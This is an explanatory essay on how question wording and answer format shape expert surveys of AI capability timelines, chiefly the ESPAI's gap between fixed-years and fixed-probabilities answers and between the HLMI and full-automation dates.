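# How question wording shapes expert surveys of what AI agents can do

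## What a survey question about AI capability asks, and what counts as a framing effect

Surveys of AI experts ask researchers when AI systems will be able to do human work, or how likely that is by some date. Newspapers and policy reports usually cite the results as a single year, which depends a good deal on how the question is worded. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, asked similar questions of two random groups of researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. One group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report both dates in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*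 (2025) and say they do not know what accounts for the gap.

This was the third round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the source of much of the evidence on question wording. To interpret a 69-year gap, a reader has to know whether the two groups received the same question in different words or two different questions.

### The parts of a capability question

Whoever writes a question about what AI can do settles five things, sometimes without noticing: whose view the respondent gives, what the system has to do, how reliably and with what resources, by when, and in what form the answer comes. An invented question about a coding agent makes these choices visible. (An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with little human direction in between.)

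> How likely do you think it is that by the end of 2028 an AI agent will be able to repair faults in unfamiliar software, each a day's work for a skilled programmer, in at least 80% of attempts and for less than the programmer's pay?

Suppose a respondent answers 60%, and the researchers then ask what share of the experts in the survey will say, at the end of 2028, that such an agent exists. The second answer is a meta-prediction, a forecast of what other people will believe. A respondent who thinks colleagues are slow to admit progress could answer 30% without contradicting the first answer. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) uses questions of this kind in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the wording of the forum page *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that AI in 2030 best matches a "rapid" scenario.

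If the agent has to do the whole of a software engineer's job, it must also talk to customers and decide what is worth building, so the answer should probably fall. If the required success rate drops from 80% to 50%, the answer must stay at 60% or rise, because any agent that meets the higher requirement also meets the lower one. Removing the limit on cost also lets more agents qualify. The ESPAI calls a task feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", whether or not any lab would choose to, so an agent that nobody has built can count.

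If the date in the question moves from 2028 to 2035, a respondent can consistently give the same probability or a higher one. Changing only the form of the answer should not change the forecast, so a respondent who gives a 60% chance by 2028 should answer 2028 when asked for the year in which the chance reaches 60%.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, includes a real question close to the invented one. The institute asked when an AI model would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, on the scale used by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. The median expert put even odds on 2030 or earlier. The median year was 2028 among superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, and 2037 among the public. All three groups answered the same question, so the differences between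 their answers come from the people rather than the wording.

### Framing effects and their look-alikes

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by wording or format when the questions compared are about the same thing. Two versions are about the same thing if a respondent with consistent beliefs would have to give them the same answer, or answers that follow from each other. If the answers to two such versions disagree by more than chance allows, there is a framing effect. Versions that fail this test differ in meaning, so different answers may be sensible. In the coding example, only the switch from a probability to a year passes the test. The other changes alter what is being forecast, though a purely verbal change to any part ("fix bugs" for "repair faults") would also pass.

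The ESPAI shows a clear framing effect. Half of its respondents estimate the probability that a milestone will be reached by given years (the fixed-years format), and half estimate the years by which that probability will reach given levels (the fixed-probabilities format). Someone who thinks a milestone has a 50% chance of being reached by 2040 should answer "50%" when given the year 2040, and "2040" when given a probability of 50%. Yet in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the fixed-years format produced systematically later dates.

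AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) on the survey's methods gives two wordings of the question on human extinction, which differ in meaning. One asks for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The other adds "within the next 100 years". A catastrophe in the year 2300 counts only under the open-ended wording, so a consistent respondent may give the time-limited version a lower probability, but not a higher one. In 2023, 47% of those who saw the open-ended wording gave at least a 10% chance, compared with 41% of those who saw the time limit. The difference in meaning could explain this gap without a framing effect.

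Misunderstanding is a separate problem, because the respondent answers a different question from the one asked. Some people gave probabilities that fall with time, such as 60% within ten years, 30% within twenty and 10% within fifty. These answers can't all be right, since anything that happens within ten years has also happened within twenty. Some of these people probably thought the three numbers had to add up to 100. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues excluded 555 answers from 206 participants because the probabilities fell. They also excluded 117 answers that summed to 100 and came from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere. Together, these made up a little under 4% of the 17,793 answers they checked. The filter catches only visible mistakes, so it misses a respondent who wrongly makes the numbers add up to 100 just once, with 20%, 30% and 50%.

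Two groups can give different answers to the same question by chance. Each task question in the 2023 survey drew around 250 answers. If 250 people who are evenly divided on a yes-or-no question are split at random into two halves, the halves will differ by five percentage points or more about two times in five. Chance differences of this size can look like contradictions. A third wording of the extinction question narrowed the cause to human inability to control advanced AI. Any such catastrophe also counts under the open-ended wording, so the narrower question should not get higher answers, but 51% gave it at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% for the open-ended wording. With 1,321 people in one group and 661 in the other, a gap that large turns up roughly one time in ten between random groups who hold the same views, so it is weak evidence of inconsistency.

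The gap between 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations is a borderline case of a framing effect. If an occupation is just a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so respondents could consistently put occupations decades later only if an occupation is more than its tasks. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint of the journal article, call the relationship debatable and leave open whether the gap is a framing effect. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked, attribute the 69-year gap to different definitions and reserve "framing effects" for shifts of ten to 15 years within one definition. But it is safer to leave the question open, because they also describe full automation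 as requiring economic deployment, whereas respondents had been told to consider feasibility and not adoption.

### Why random assignment matters

A split ballot is an experiment inside a survey in which random groups of respondents get different versions of a question. Random assignment means the groups hold the same opinions on average, so a difference in their answers too large to be noise must come from the versions.

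Other comparisons allow for explanations besides wording. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. If one wording went to a conference where 60% of people had studied in Asia and another to a conference where 20% had, the forecasts could differ by about four years even if the wording made no difference. Forecasts also change over time. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date for machines to do every task moved from 2060 to 2047 with the wording unchanged, after a year that included the launch of ChatGPT. Someone comparing a 2022 question with a reworded one from 2023 might therefore attribute to the wording a shift that events had caused.

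Asking the same person both versions of a question doesn't fully substitute for asking different people each version, because the person may notice the similarity and make their answers consistent. The ESPAI survey team kept each respondent in one answer format throughout to limit confusion.

Split ballots sometimes show no difference between wordings. In 2023 AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise research on AI safety. Half of the respondents saw four examples of such research, and the other half also saw a fifth, about bias in AI systems. The fifth example did not affect the results, and Grace and colleagues pooled the two halves.

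Random assignment can show that two versions of a question produce different answers, but not which difference between the versions is responsible. In the case of the 2047 and 2116 dates, chance decided who got the task question and who got the occupation question, so the gap is not due to who answered. But the question about all occupations followed a series about particular jobs, while the task question did not, and the two also differed in other respects. To test whether any one of these differences caused the gap, researchers would have to vary it alone.

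### Probability curves, medians and aggregate forecasts

A date such as 2047 summarizes many people's forecasts, each of which spreads probability over a range of years. When someone estimates the chance that machines will reach a milestone by 2030, by 2040, by 2050 and so on, their answers plotted against the years form a probability curve, which can rise or stay level but never fall. The year in which the curve crosses 50% is that person's median, meaning they think the milestone is as likely to come before that year as after it. A median gives little information about confidence. Two people can share a median of 2047 when one is nearly sure the milestone will come in the 2040s and the other gives real weight to both 2030 and 2100.

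ESPAI respondents supply three points on their curve. The survey team fits a gamma distribution to these points, which is a smooth curve that starts at zero in the present and approaches 100% in the far future. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three points exactly and only approximates the person's answers. Answers of "never" have no natural place on such a curve, so for 2023 the team entered them as 100 million years.

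The team computes the aggregate forecast curve by averaging the probabilities on all the respondents' curves for each year. If three invented respondents give 80%, 40% and 5% for 2035, and 90%, 60% and 15% for 2040, the aggregate is about 42% in 2035 and 55% in 2040, and it crosses 50% around 2038. Averaging the respondents' medians would be a different calculation. If the most sceptical respondent moved their median from 2090 to 2190 without changing their figures for 2035 and 2040, the average of the medians would move 33 years later, but the aggregate would still cross 50% around 2038.

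Using the median answer instead of the aggregate forecast also changes the result. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first ESPAI, reports a median answer of 100 years for a 50% chance that all occupations will be automated. The aggregate forecast from the same round was 120 years (2136). Some of that difference may come from answer format, since the aggregate also includes people who answered in the fixed-years format.

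### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, has run the ESPAI four times with nearly identical questions. The team contacts researchers who have recently published papers at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, rather than choosing experts by reputation. Since 2023, it has also contacted researchers who published at ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

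| Round | People invited | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two venues | 352 | Somewhat higher than in 2023 |
| 2022 | A random half of the authors at two venues | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues (18,459 working addresses) | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | Authors at six venues (19,874 addresses) | 2,052, with 1,580 left for analysis | 10% |

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the count for 2016, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the details for 2024. The 2024 team set aside replies from people it had invited by mistake. It collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so even the newest ESPAI figures predate most of the agents now in use.

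Each respondent gets a random subset of the questions. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents, which keeps the questionnaire short. The random assignment is also why 1,714 people answered the 2023 question about all tasks but only 774 answered the one about all occupations. Each person estimated dates for four of the 39 individual tasks. Before adding new questions, the team asked test respondents to think aloud as they answered, to learn how they understood the wording.

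Most of the people invited never reply. To limit the resulting bias, the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team offered everyone $50 after a paid pilot group responded at a much higher rate than an unpaid one. According to Portfolio, the team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies, who see the newest agents first, are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the six venues. Some bias surely remains, which weakens any claim about what AI researchers as a whole believe. It affects comparisons between wordings much less, because participants are randomly assigned to versions and 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it.

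## Asking for a year or asking for a probability

The ESPAI asks about the timing of every milestone in both the fixed-probabilities and the fixed-years format. For the task of building a website that can process payments, respondents in the fixed-probabilities format estimate how many years it will take until there is a small chance (10%), an even chance (50%) and a high chance (90%) that AI can do it. In the fixed-years format, they estimate how likely it is that AI will be able to do it within 10, 20 and 50 years.

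The years offered differ slightly between questions. The last was 50 years away in the question about all occupations but 40 in the one about HLMI, the milestone at which machines can do every task. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the project's own page on the survey, lists 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues explain in a footnote that the 40 began as a mistake in an earlier round, and that they kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives 10, 25 and 50 years for the 2016 round, so either the mistake dates from 2022 or the paper describes the 2016 questions imprecisely.

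### One curve, read in two directions

The 2016 paper calls the two formats "logically equivalent", since both ask for three points on the same probability curve.

As an illustration, suppose someone thinks that every year brings the same chance of HLMI, provided it hasn't arrived already. If their median is *m* years away, then

probability within *t* years = 1 − 0.5^(*t*/*m*)

A median of 17 years corresponds to a chance of about 4% a year, which implies a 33% probability within 10 years and 56% within 20. A median of 34 years corresponds to about 2% a year, which implies 18% within 10 years and 33% within 20. Someone whose median is 17 years should answer "17 years" when asked how long it will take for the probability to reach 50%, and "56%" when asked for the probability within 20 years. If the same person answers "33%" to the second question, the change of format has doubled their median.

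### The size of the gap

The medians in this illustration are the actual 2023 results for HLMI. Respondents given fixed probabilities collectively put the 50% point 17 years away, and those given fixed years put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two results.

The 17-year gap between the two formats is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023. A survey team that switched formats between rounds could report a large change of opinion when nobody had changed their mind. ESPAI used both formats in both rounds, and Grace and colleagues also tested the change among fixed-probabilities respondents alone. Those respondents' 50% dates for HLMI moved earlier by about 12 years, on an average that excludes the most extreme answers (95% interval: 8 to 17 years).

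Comparisons with other surveys are less reliable. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, other recent surveys on the timing of HLMI had used fixed probabilities. This difference in format would probably make a combined ESPAI date later than one from those surveys, even if the respondents held the same opinions.

The 2016 team found an effect of format in all its forecasting questions and in its pilot studies. For HLMI, it regressed the logarithm of each person's median on format, controlling for gender, citations, seniority and region of undergraduate study. The coefficient for format (−0.34, p = 0.044) means that fixed-probabilities respondents had medians about 29% shorter. The standard error is large enough that the true reduction could be anywhere from almost zero to a half, so the 2016 and 2023 results don't show that the effect has grown. Region mattered more than format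 in 2016, when respondents who studied in North America had medians nearly three times as long as those who studied in Asia.

These figures all depend on fitted curves, which could in principle create some of the gap. The raw answers rule that out as the main cause. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data that AI Impacts published, tabulates what people typed before any processing. For HLMI the answers were:

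| Format | What respondents estimated | Median answer | Middle 70% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | Years until a 10% chance | 5 years | 2 to 20 years |
| Fixed probabilities | Years until a 50% chance | 20 years | 7 to 50 years |
| Fixed probabilities | Years until a 90% chance | 50 years | 15 to 100 years |
| Fixed years | Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% to 50% |
| Fixed years | Chance within 20 years | 30% | 4% to 75% |
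| Fixed years | Chance within 40 years | 50% | 10% to 95% |

The two groups' answers can be compared at 20 years without fitting a curve. In the fixed-probabilities group, half the respondents thought the chance of HLMI would reach 50% within 20 years. If the other group held the same beliefs, its median probability for 20 years would also be 50%, but it was 30%. Its median was 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40 years, twice the 5 and 20 years that the fixed-probabilities group gave for the same chances.

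Answers to the question about retail salespeople show the same thing for a single job. When asked how likely it was that machines could do the job by 2043, the median respondent said 50%. In the fixed-probabilities format, where respondents gave the year in which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% answered 2043 or earlier, so the typical forecast was later when respondents were given a year.

Answers still vary more between individuals than between question formats. Among respondents given fixed probabilities, the middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance of HLMI range from 7 to 50 years.

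### From three answers to a curve

The survey team uses gamma curves to combine answers from the group that gave years and the group that gave probabilities. For each person, the team picks the curve with the smallest squared differences between the probabilities the person gave and those on the curve.

Suppose one person had given all three of the median fixed-probabilities answers in the table. A gamma curve fits these answers well, giving about 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 88% at 50. Based on that curve, the same person should have answered roughly 25% for 10 years, 50% for 20 and 80% for 40 in the other format. The actual median answers to those questions were 10%, 30% and 50%.

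Gamma curves fit other answers badly. Adamczewski found that when a curve can't pass near all three points, it tends to match two and ignore the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, cutting the chance that it takes longer from 10% to 0.02%. This can happen because, under the squared-difference rule, a gap of a few percentage points counts the same near 99% as near 50%. Adamczewski informally estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor.

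The format also determines which part of the curve respondents were not asked about. The 2023 aggregate gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to build the payment website by 2028. Respondents in the fixed-years format saw no date before 2033, so their contribution to the 2028 figure comes entirely from the gamma curve fitted to their answers about later years. The same applies to other tasks that respondents expected AI to do soon, such as downloading and fine-tuning a language model.

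For distant milestones, fixed-years answers don't cover the later part of the probability curve. When asked about the automation of all occupations, the median fixed-years respondent gave 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. At least 15% of that group answered 0% for 50 years, which fits any curve that stays near zero until then, whether it starts to rise in 2080 or in 2500. Half of the evidence for the 2116 date comes from respondents who were asked about no year later than 2073.

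The formats also invite different mistakes. Only people who fill in percentages can wrongly make them add up to 100. Some people who were asked for a number of years typed a calendar year, such as 2033 instead of 10, and the team corrected these answers by subtraction. The question that people skipped most often in 2023 also used the fixed-probabilities format. It asked when the job of AI researcher would become fully automatable, and about 10% of those who saw it left it blank.

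### How much the analyst's choices matter

Adamczewski tested which of an analyst's choices in processing the raw answers affect the published date. He replaced the gamma distribution with curves that pass exactly through all three of a person's points, tried other standard families of curves, and changed the rule for measuring how closely a curve fits the points. The aggregate forecast hardly changed. He suggests this is because most of the original fits were acceptable, though he says he does not fully understand why the effect is so small.

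The averaging method made more difference. The survey team averages people's probabilities. Averaging their years would not work, because "never" is entered as 100 million years and a few such answers outweigh all the others. The mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, and roughly one "never" in 200 answers is enough to produce that. Averaging odds instead of probabilities gives extreme views more weight. For example, the ordinary mean of 0.1% and 10% is about 5%, while the average based on odds is about 1%. But a single answer of 0% can make the odds-based average zero, and many respondents gave exactly 0% or 100%.

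Adamczewski chose the median probability for each year but reported very low confidence that it improves on the mean. The median produces a more confident forecast. In the early years, most people give low probabilities and a few give high ones, which lifts the mean above the median. In later years, most people give high probabilities and a few give low ones, which pulls the mean below the median. The median curve therefore starts lower and ends higher than the mean curve, with more of its probability in between.

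These choices largely cancel out at the 50% point. Using his preferred curves and the median, Adamczewski gets 50% dates for tasks and for occupations that are very similar to the published ones. Changing the question format, however, moves the 50% point for HLMI from 17 years to 34. The format therefore matters far more to the 50% date than the curve or the type of average, though the type of average also matters to the 20% and 80% dates.

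Only one of his decisions, to pool the answers about tasks and occupations, moves the 50% date a long way. Weighted equally, the pooled answers give a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He pooled them because he expected readers to remember a single number and to choose the one that suited them. Of the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results, seven gave a date for tasks or occupations, and six of those gave only the date for tasks. The pooled date is meaningful only if the two questions are about the same event. This doubt doesn't apply to the two answer formats, which share one definition of the milestone.

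### Why the formats might give different answers

Grace and colleagues report the effect without explaining it. It also occurs outside AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* credits two works by Thomas Wallsten and co-authors, on how to elicit probability forecasts of quantities, with documenting differences between the formats. Several known habits in how people state probabilities could explain the effect. They would produce different patterns, so the raw answers offer a rough test of which are responsible.

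The years a question offers may act as hints. A respondent who has never thought about the date of HLMI might see 10, 20 and 40 years, assume that the survey team considers this the relevant period, and spread their probability over it. If so, offering 5, 10 and 20 years would bring the forecasts forward. The hints should also make forecasts later for near milestones and earlier for distant ones, so the fixed-years format should add less delay, or none, when people expect a milestone to be far off. There is some sign of this in the typical wait for a 10% chance, which doubles from 5 years to 10 for HLMI in the fixed-years format but rises only from 40 years to 50 for all occupations. Hints can't fully explain the answers, since people did not spread their probability in the same way for every milestone. The median chance within 20 years was 30% for all tasks and 2% for all occupations.

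People may also avoid extreme probabilities, writing 10% when they believe 3%, or 90% when they believe 98%. This can only happen in the fixed-years format, because the other format supplies the probabilities. It would make the fixed-years curve too flat, with the 10% point too early, the 90% point too late and the 50% point about right. The HLMI answers don't fit this pattern, because the 10% point came later in the fixed-years format and the 50% point moved by 20 years. Many respondents also gave extreme probabilities, with more than a quarter giving a 100% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2073.

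A third possibility is that people give too narrow a range of years. Someone whose best guess is 20 years may put the 10% point at 15 and the 90% point at 30, though their real uncertainty is much wider. That would make the fixed-probabilities curve too steep, so its 90% point would come too early. This fits the data, since the median respondent in this format reached 90% at 50 years, whereas the median in the fixed-years format was only 50% at 40 years. But the 10% point should then come too late, and for HLMI it came earlier than in the fixed-years format. Narrow ranges also wouldn't explain a shift in the 50% point.

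If respondents avoided extremes or gave narrow ranges, the two curves would cross somewhere near 50%. In the HLMI answers, one curve instead seems to be later than the other at every level people were asked about. Respondents could produce this pattern by starting from a low number and adjusting too little. If they answer in the order in which the papers list the questions, the fixed-probabilities group begins with the 10% chance, writes a small number of years, and may then not go high enough for 50% and 90%, which would make its dates too early. The fixed-years group begins with the nearest year, writes a small probability, and may not go high enough for the later years, which would make its dates too late. This is conjecture, but a split ballot could test it by asking for the 90% point or the most distant year first. If the explanation is right, reversing the order should shrink the gap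 or reverse it. Varying the years offered in the same experiment would show how much of the gap comes from hints.

### Which format is more accurate

Nobody has shown that either format gives better forecasts of AI. In 2016 the survey team found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature, and for the 2023 round Grace and colleagues still say they do not know which format is more accurate. In the journal version, they count framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts in general, because if a seemingly unimportant change to a question changes the answers a lot, the answers to any one version are unreliable.

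HLMI won't soon provide a test of which wording gives more accurate forecasts, and even its arrival may not settle the question. Assuming a constant yearly chance of HLMI, the fixed-probabilities result implies a 56% chance within 20 years and the fixed-years result implies 33%. If HLMI did arrive within that time, the evidence would favour the fixed-probabilities forecast by less than two to one.

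The individual tasks offer a better test, because there are many of them and some have short horizons. The ten-year forecasts from the 2016 round came due in the middle of 2026. A researcher could decide which of that round's 32 tasks AI could do by then and check each format's probabilities against the outcomes. Some tasks had as few as 24 respondents across both formats, so the researcher would need to analyze all the tasks together. Even then, the 32 tasks would provide much less evidence than 32 independent tests. If AI generally progressed faster than respondents expected, the format with the earlier dates would do better on most tasks, even if only because its bias happened to be in the right direction. A convincing result would need several rounds, including some over periods when progress was slower than people expected.

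## Tasks or occupations, feasible or in use

Changing the answer format moved the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 17 years, and asking about occupations instead of tasks moves it several times as far. HLMI requires unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor (FAOL) requires the same for every occupation. The instructions for both are to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

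Taken literally, FAOL is if anything the easier milestone, since it covers only work that is somebody's occupation, while "every task" has no such limit. Yet respondents have put it decades later in every round:

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap | FAOL wait ÷ HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 (45 years away) | 2136 (120 years away) | 75 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 (38 years away) | 2164 (142 years away) | 104 years | 3.7 |
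| 2023 | 2047 (24 years away) | 2116 (93 years away) | 69 years | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | 2042 (18 years away) | 2098 (74 years away) | 56 years | 4.1 |

The first three pairs of dates are from Grace and colleagues and the last is from Portfolio. In a preliminary account of the 2022 round, Grace (2022) puts HLMI in 2059 rather than 2060, and Portfolio uses that figure too. Grace also says that leaving the FAOL answers out of that forecast biases it, because those answers were much later in 2016.

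The gap between HLMI and FAOL has shrunk from 104 years to 56 since 2022, but only because respondents now expect both milestones sooner. Relative to the wait for HLMI, FAOL is further off than in 2016. FAOL forecasts are also less volatile than they look. Between 2022 and 2023 the FAOL date moved 48 years and the HLMI date only 13, but both waits shortened by roughly 35%.

The exact FAOL dates depend on extrapolated curves, but FAOL forecasts are later than HLMI forecasts regardless. In the 2023 aggregate forecast, even a 10% chance was more than three times as far away for FAOL (2037) as for HLMI (2027).

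### The argument for a framing effect

Someone who thinks the gap is a framing effect could argue as follows:

1. Every occupation consists of tasks.
2. If machines can do each task in an occupation better and more cheaply than people, they can do the whole occupation better and more cheaply.
3. So once machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, and FAOL comes no later than HLMI.
4. Occupations between them involve almost every kind of task, so HLMI can't come long after FAOL.
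5. The two dates should therefore nearly coincide. Chance decided who answered which question, so a large gap must come from how the survey team asked.

Whether occupations consist of tasks depends on what counts as a task. The survey team seems to have used the word broadly, since its definition of FAOL refers to an occupation as "the task". Respondents may have read it more narrowly, because most of the 39 tasks in the survey have clear instructions and a clear end, such as transcribing speech or folding laundry. A bookkeeper has tasks like these, such as entering invoices and reconciling accounts. But a good bookkeeper also notices when a supplier has stopped sending invoices and works out whether it matters, which nobody assigns as a task. A respondent who counts only well-specified work as tasks can, without contradiction, expect machines to be able to do every task long before they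 can do every occupation. For that respondent, the two questions differ in meaning, so the gap between the answers isn't a framing effect.

This reading makes some gap reasonable, but a gap of 69 years requires the strong belief that machines able to outperform people at every well-specified task, including those in AI research and robotics, would still need that long to master the rest.

Accumulating errors don't by themselves stop machines that can do each task from doing the whole occupation, because HLMI requires machines to be better than people at every task, and people's errors accumulate too. A machine that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time completes all of them without a mistake in only 37% of attempts, but a person who gets each step right 98% of the time does so in only 13%. People manage long jobs anyway because they notice and repair their mistakes. If noticing and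 repairing mistakes is a task, HLMI already includes it. If it isn't, the objection is the same as in the bookkeeper example. Costs also add up, so machines that are cheaper at each task are cheaper overall, unless passing work between them is expensive.

Even if the claim that occupations involve almost every kind of task is false, that can't explain why respondents put HLMI earlier than FAOL. If some tasks belong to no occupation, HLMI should come later.

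The 2023 answers about individual occupations are harder to reconcile with the HLMI date. Respondents expected surgeons and AI researchers to become automatable later than the other group expected HLMI. The disagreement therefore appears even when respondents don't have to consider all occupations, or an unusual job that might take a century to automate.

Another forecast from the same survey is close to the one for HLMI. Grace and colleagues asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they began working in it, and extended that rate into the future. If an area had covered a third of the distance in ten years, for example, the rest would take another 20. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because a research area such as speech recognition is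 more like a task than an occupation, and people who think of tasks narrowly would produce the same pattern.

So the argument works if "task" has its broad sense, but the published dates can't show which sense respondents used. A split ballot could test this by also telling half of the people who get the HLMI question that a task can be as large as running a hospital ward for a year. If reading "task" narrowly causes the gap, that half's date should move most of the way towards the FAOL date.

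### Other differences between the two questions

In the preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest several other causes. Two are visible in the questionnaire, and two are misreadings that the team thought possible after testing the questions on people.

Only the HLMI question began with the instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". If this explains the gap, respondents to the FAOL question must have thought it very likely that wars, pandemics or other disasters would hold AI back. In the fixed-years format, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. If the two milestones are the same event and a disruption would prevent it, the FAOL figure is the HLMI figure multiplied by the chance of avoiding a disruption, which must then be about 7%. Medians don't multiply exactly, but even as a rough estimate, this implies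 that respondents were over 90% sure that a disaster would stop AI research by 2043. A survey could easily test the explanation by showing the same assumption to half of the FAOL group. If the assumption matters, that half should give a much earlier date than the other half.

The FAOL question also came at the end of a series. Respondents first estimated when machines would be able to do the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable and estimated a date for it. Someone who has just written 2090 for that occupation would contradict themselves by writing 2060 for all occupations. Respondents to the HLMI question had no such list and may have pictured ordinary tasks rather than the hardest ones. If so, the series makes the FAOL date later by reminding people of difficult cases,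 and the later date may be the more considered one.

To isolate this effect, the survey team could ask one group about FAOL first, another after the four named occupations, and a third after the complete series. Each group should give later dates than the one before. The team could also ask the HLMI question after the series, which should also make its dates later. However, the question about the last occupation can't explain the late dates for surgeons and AI researchers, because respondents gave those dates before reaching it.

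Respondents may also have included physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks. Plumbing and nursing come to mind more easily as jobs than as tasks, and robots might take decades longer than software. If so, the gap should nearly disappear when both questions cover only computer work, and the HLMI date should be later when the question mentions physical work. A survey with four groups could test both predictions by telling half of each question's respondents to consider only computer work and the other half to include physical work.

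The existing answers give this explanation limited support. In 2023, respondents expected machines to be able to fold laundry within ten years, and to prove publishable mathematical theorems about 20 years after writing a bestselling novel. Physical tasks were therefore not always expected later than other tasks. Respondents also expected AI research, even though it is mostly computer work, to become automatable later than HLMI.

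The last suggestion is that respondents thought about feasibility for HLMI and adoption for FAOL, despite identical instructions. "Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which machines do the work, whereas "high-level machine intelligence" sounds like a property of machines. A split ballot could test this by giving half of the respondents a different name, such as "full automatability of labor", with the same definition. If the old name suggests adoption, the new one should produce earlier dates. Another version could ask half of the respondents both when machines could do every occupation and when they actually will. Respondents who expect society to change slowly could then express that in the second answer, and the first should move closer to the HLMI date.

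These causes could operate together. Three differences that each made the wait 60% longer would multiply it by about four, which is the ratio in the two most recent surveys. An experiment that varies one of them might then close only a third of the gap on a logarithmic scale, and a survey team expecting a single cause could wrongly conclude that the difference it tested was unimportant. According to Portfolio, the team behind the December 2024 survey is still unsure what causes the gap and thinks that definitions and wording may both contribute.

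It would also help to show some respondents both definitions side by side. Their wish to be consistent, which gets in the way of measuring a wording effect, is useful here. Those who still put FAOL 50 years later evidently don't think the two definitions describe the same event. If most respondents instead change one of their dates, their original answers were inconsistent by their own standards, and the date they change would show which question had misled them.

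### Feasible, public and in use

A survey question might refer to any of several stages, of which adoption is the last. A task may be feasible in the ESPAI's sense even if no existing system does it. In a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, Zhang and colleagues asked when milestones would be achieved and made public. A system that a company keeps for its own use would satisfy the ESPAI's definition but not theirs. General use comes later, after employers have bought the system, reorganised the work around it and met any legal requirements.

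A consistent respondent never gives a later stage an earlier date. For an AI agent that does accounts, the answers might be 2027 for when it is feasible, 2028 for when it is publicly available and 2036 for when most firms use it. If someone compares the feasibility date from one survey with the date for use in most firms from another, they will find a nine-year gap even though the respondents may agree.

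Economists expect a large gap between what AI can do and how much it is used. In a 2026 study involving the Forecasting Research Institute, 69 economists considered a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI completes years of research in days and acts with the independence of a chief executive. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports that even in this scenario they expected 59.3% of American adults to be in the labour force in 2030, compared with about 61.9% now. The ESPAI surveyed AI researchers, not economists, and 2030 leaves little time for adoption. But if those researchers think similarly, a late FAOL date may mostly reflect their expectations about employers and regulators.

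Survey teams can ask about ability and consequences separately. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) did this in *The AI expectations gap*, which surveyed American adults and staff at Anthropic, the AI company that published the survey. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least 80% of their current work, but only 5% of American workers thought the same of their own jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the strength of this link was very similar. The groups therefore disagreed much more about what AI will be able to do than about how that would affect jobs.

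The question about one's own work also avoids the word "every". An accountant who thinks AI will manage most of the job but never the meetings with clients can answer 80%, but would have to decide whether those meetings count if asked about full automation. Respondents also know their own occupation well, whereas few AI researchers know surgery well. But the shares are hard to combine into a date for all occupations, because the remaining 20% of one job may require the same few abilities as the remaining 20% of another.

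The same survey shows a contrast similar to the one between HLMI and FAOL. It found that 39% of American adults and 91% of Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030. Both groups were more willing to predict this than to predict that AI would be competent at most of their own ordinary work. These answers are consistent, since an AI system might make a great discovery in chemistry and still be unable to run a restaurant. But they suggest that people find it easier to imagine AI doing a difficult task than taking over a familiar job.

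### Definitions in other surveys

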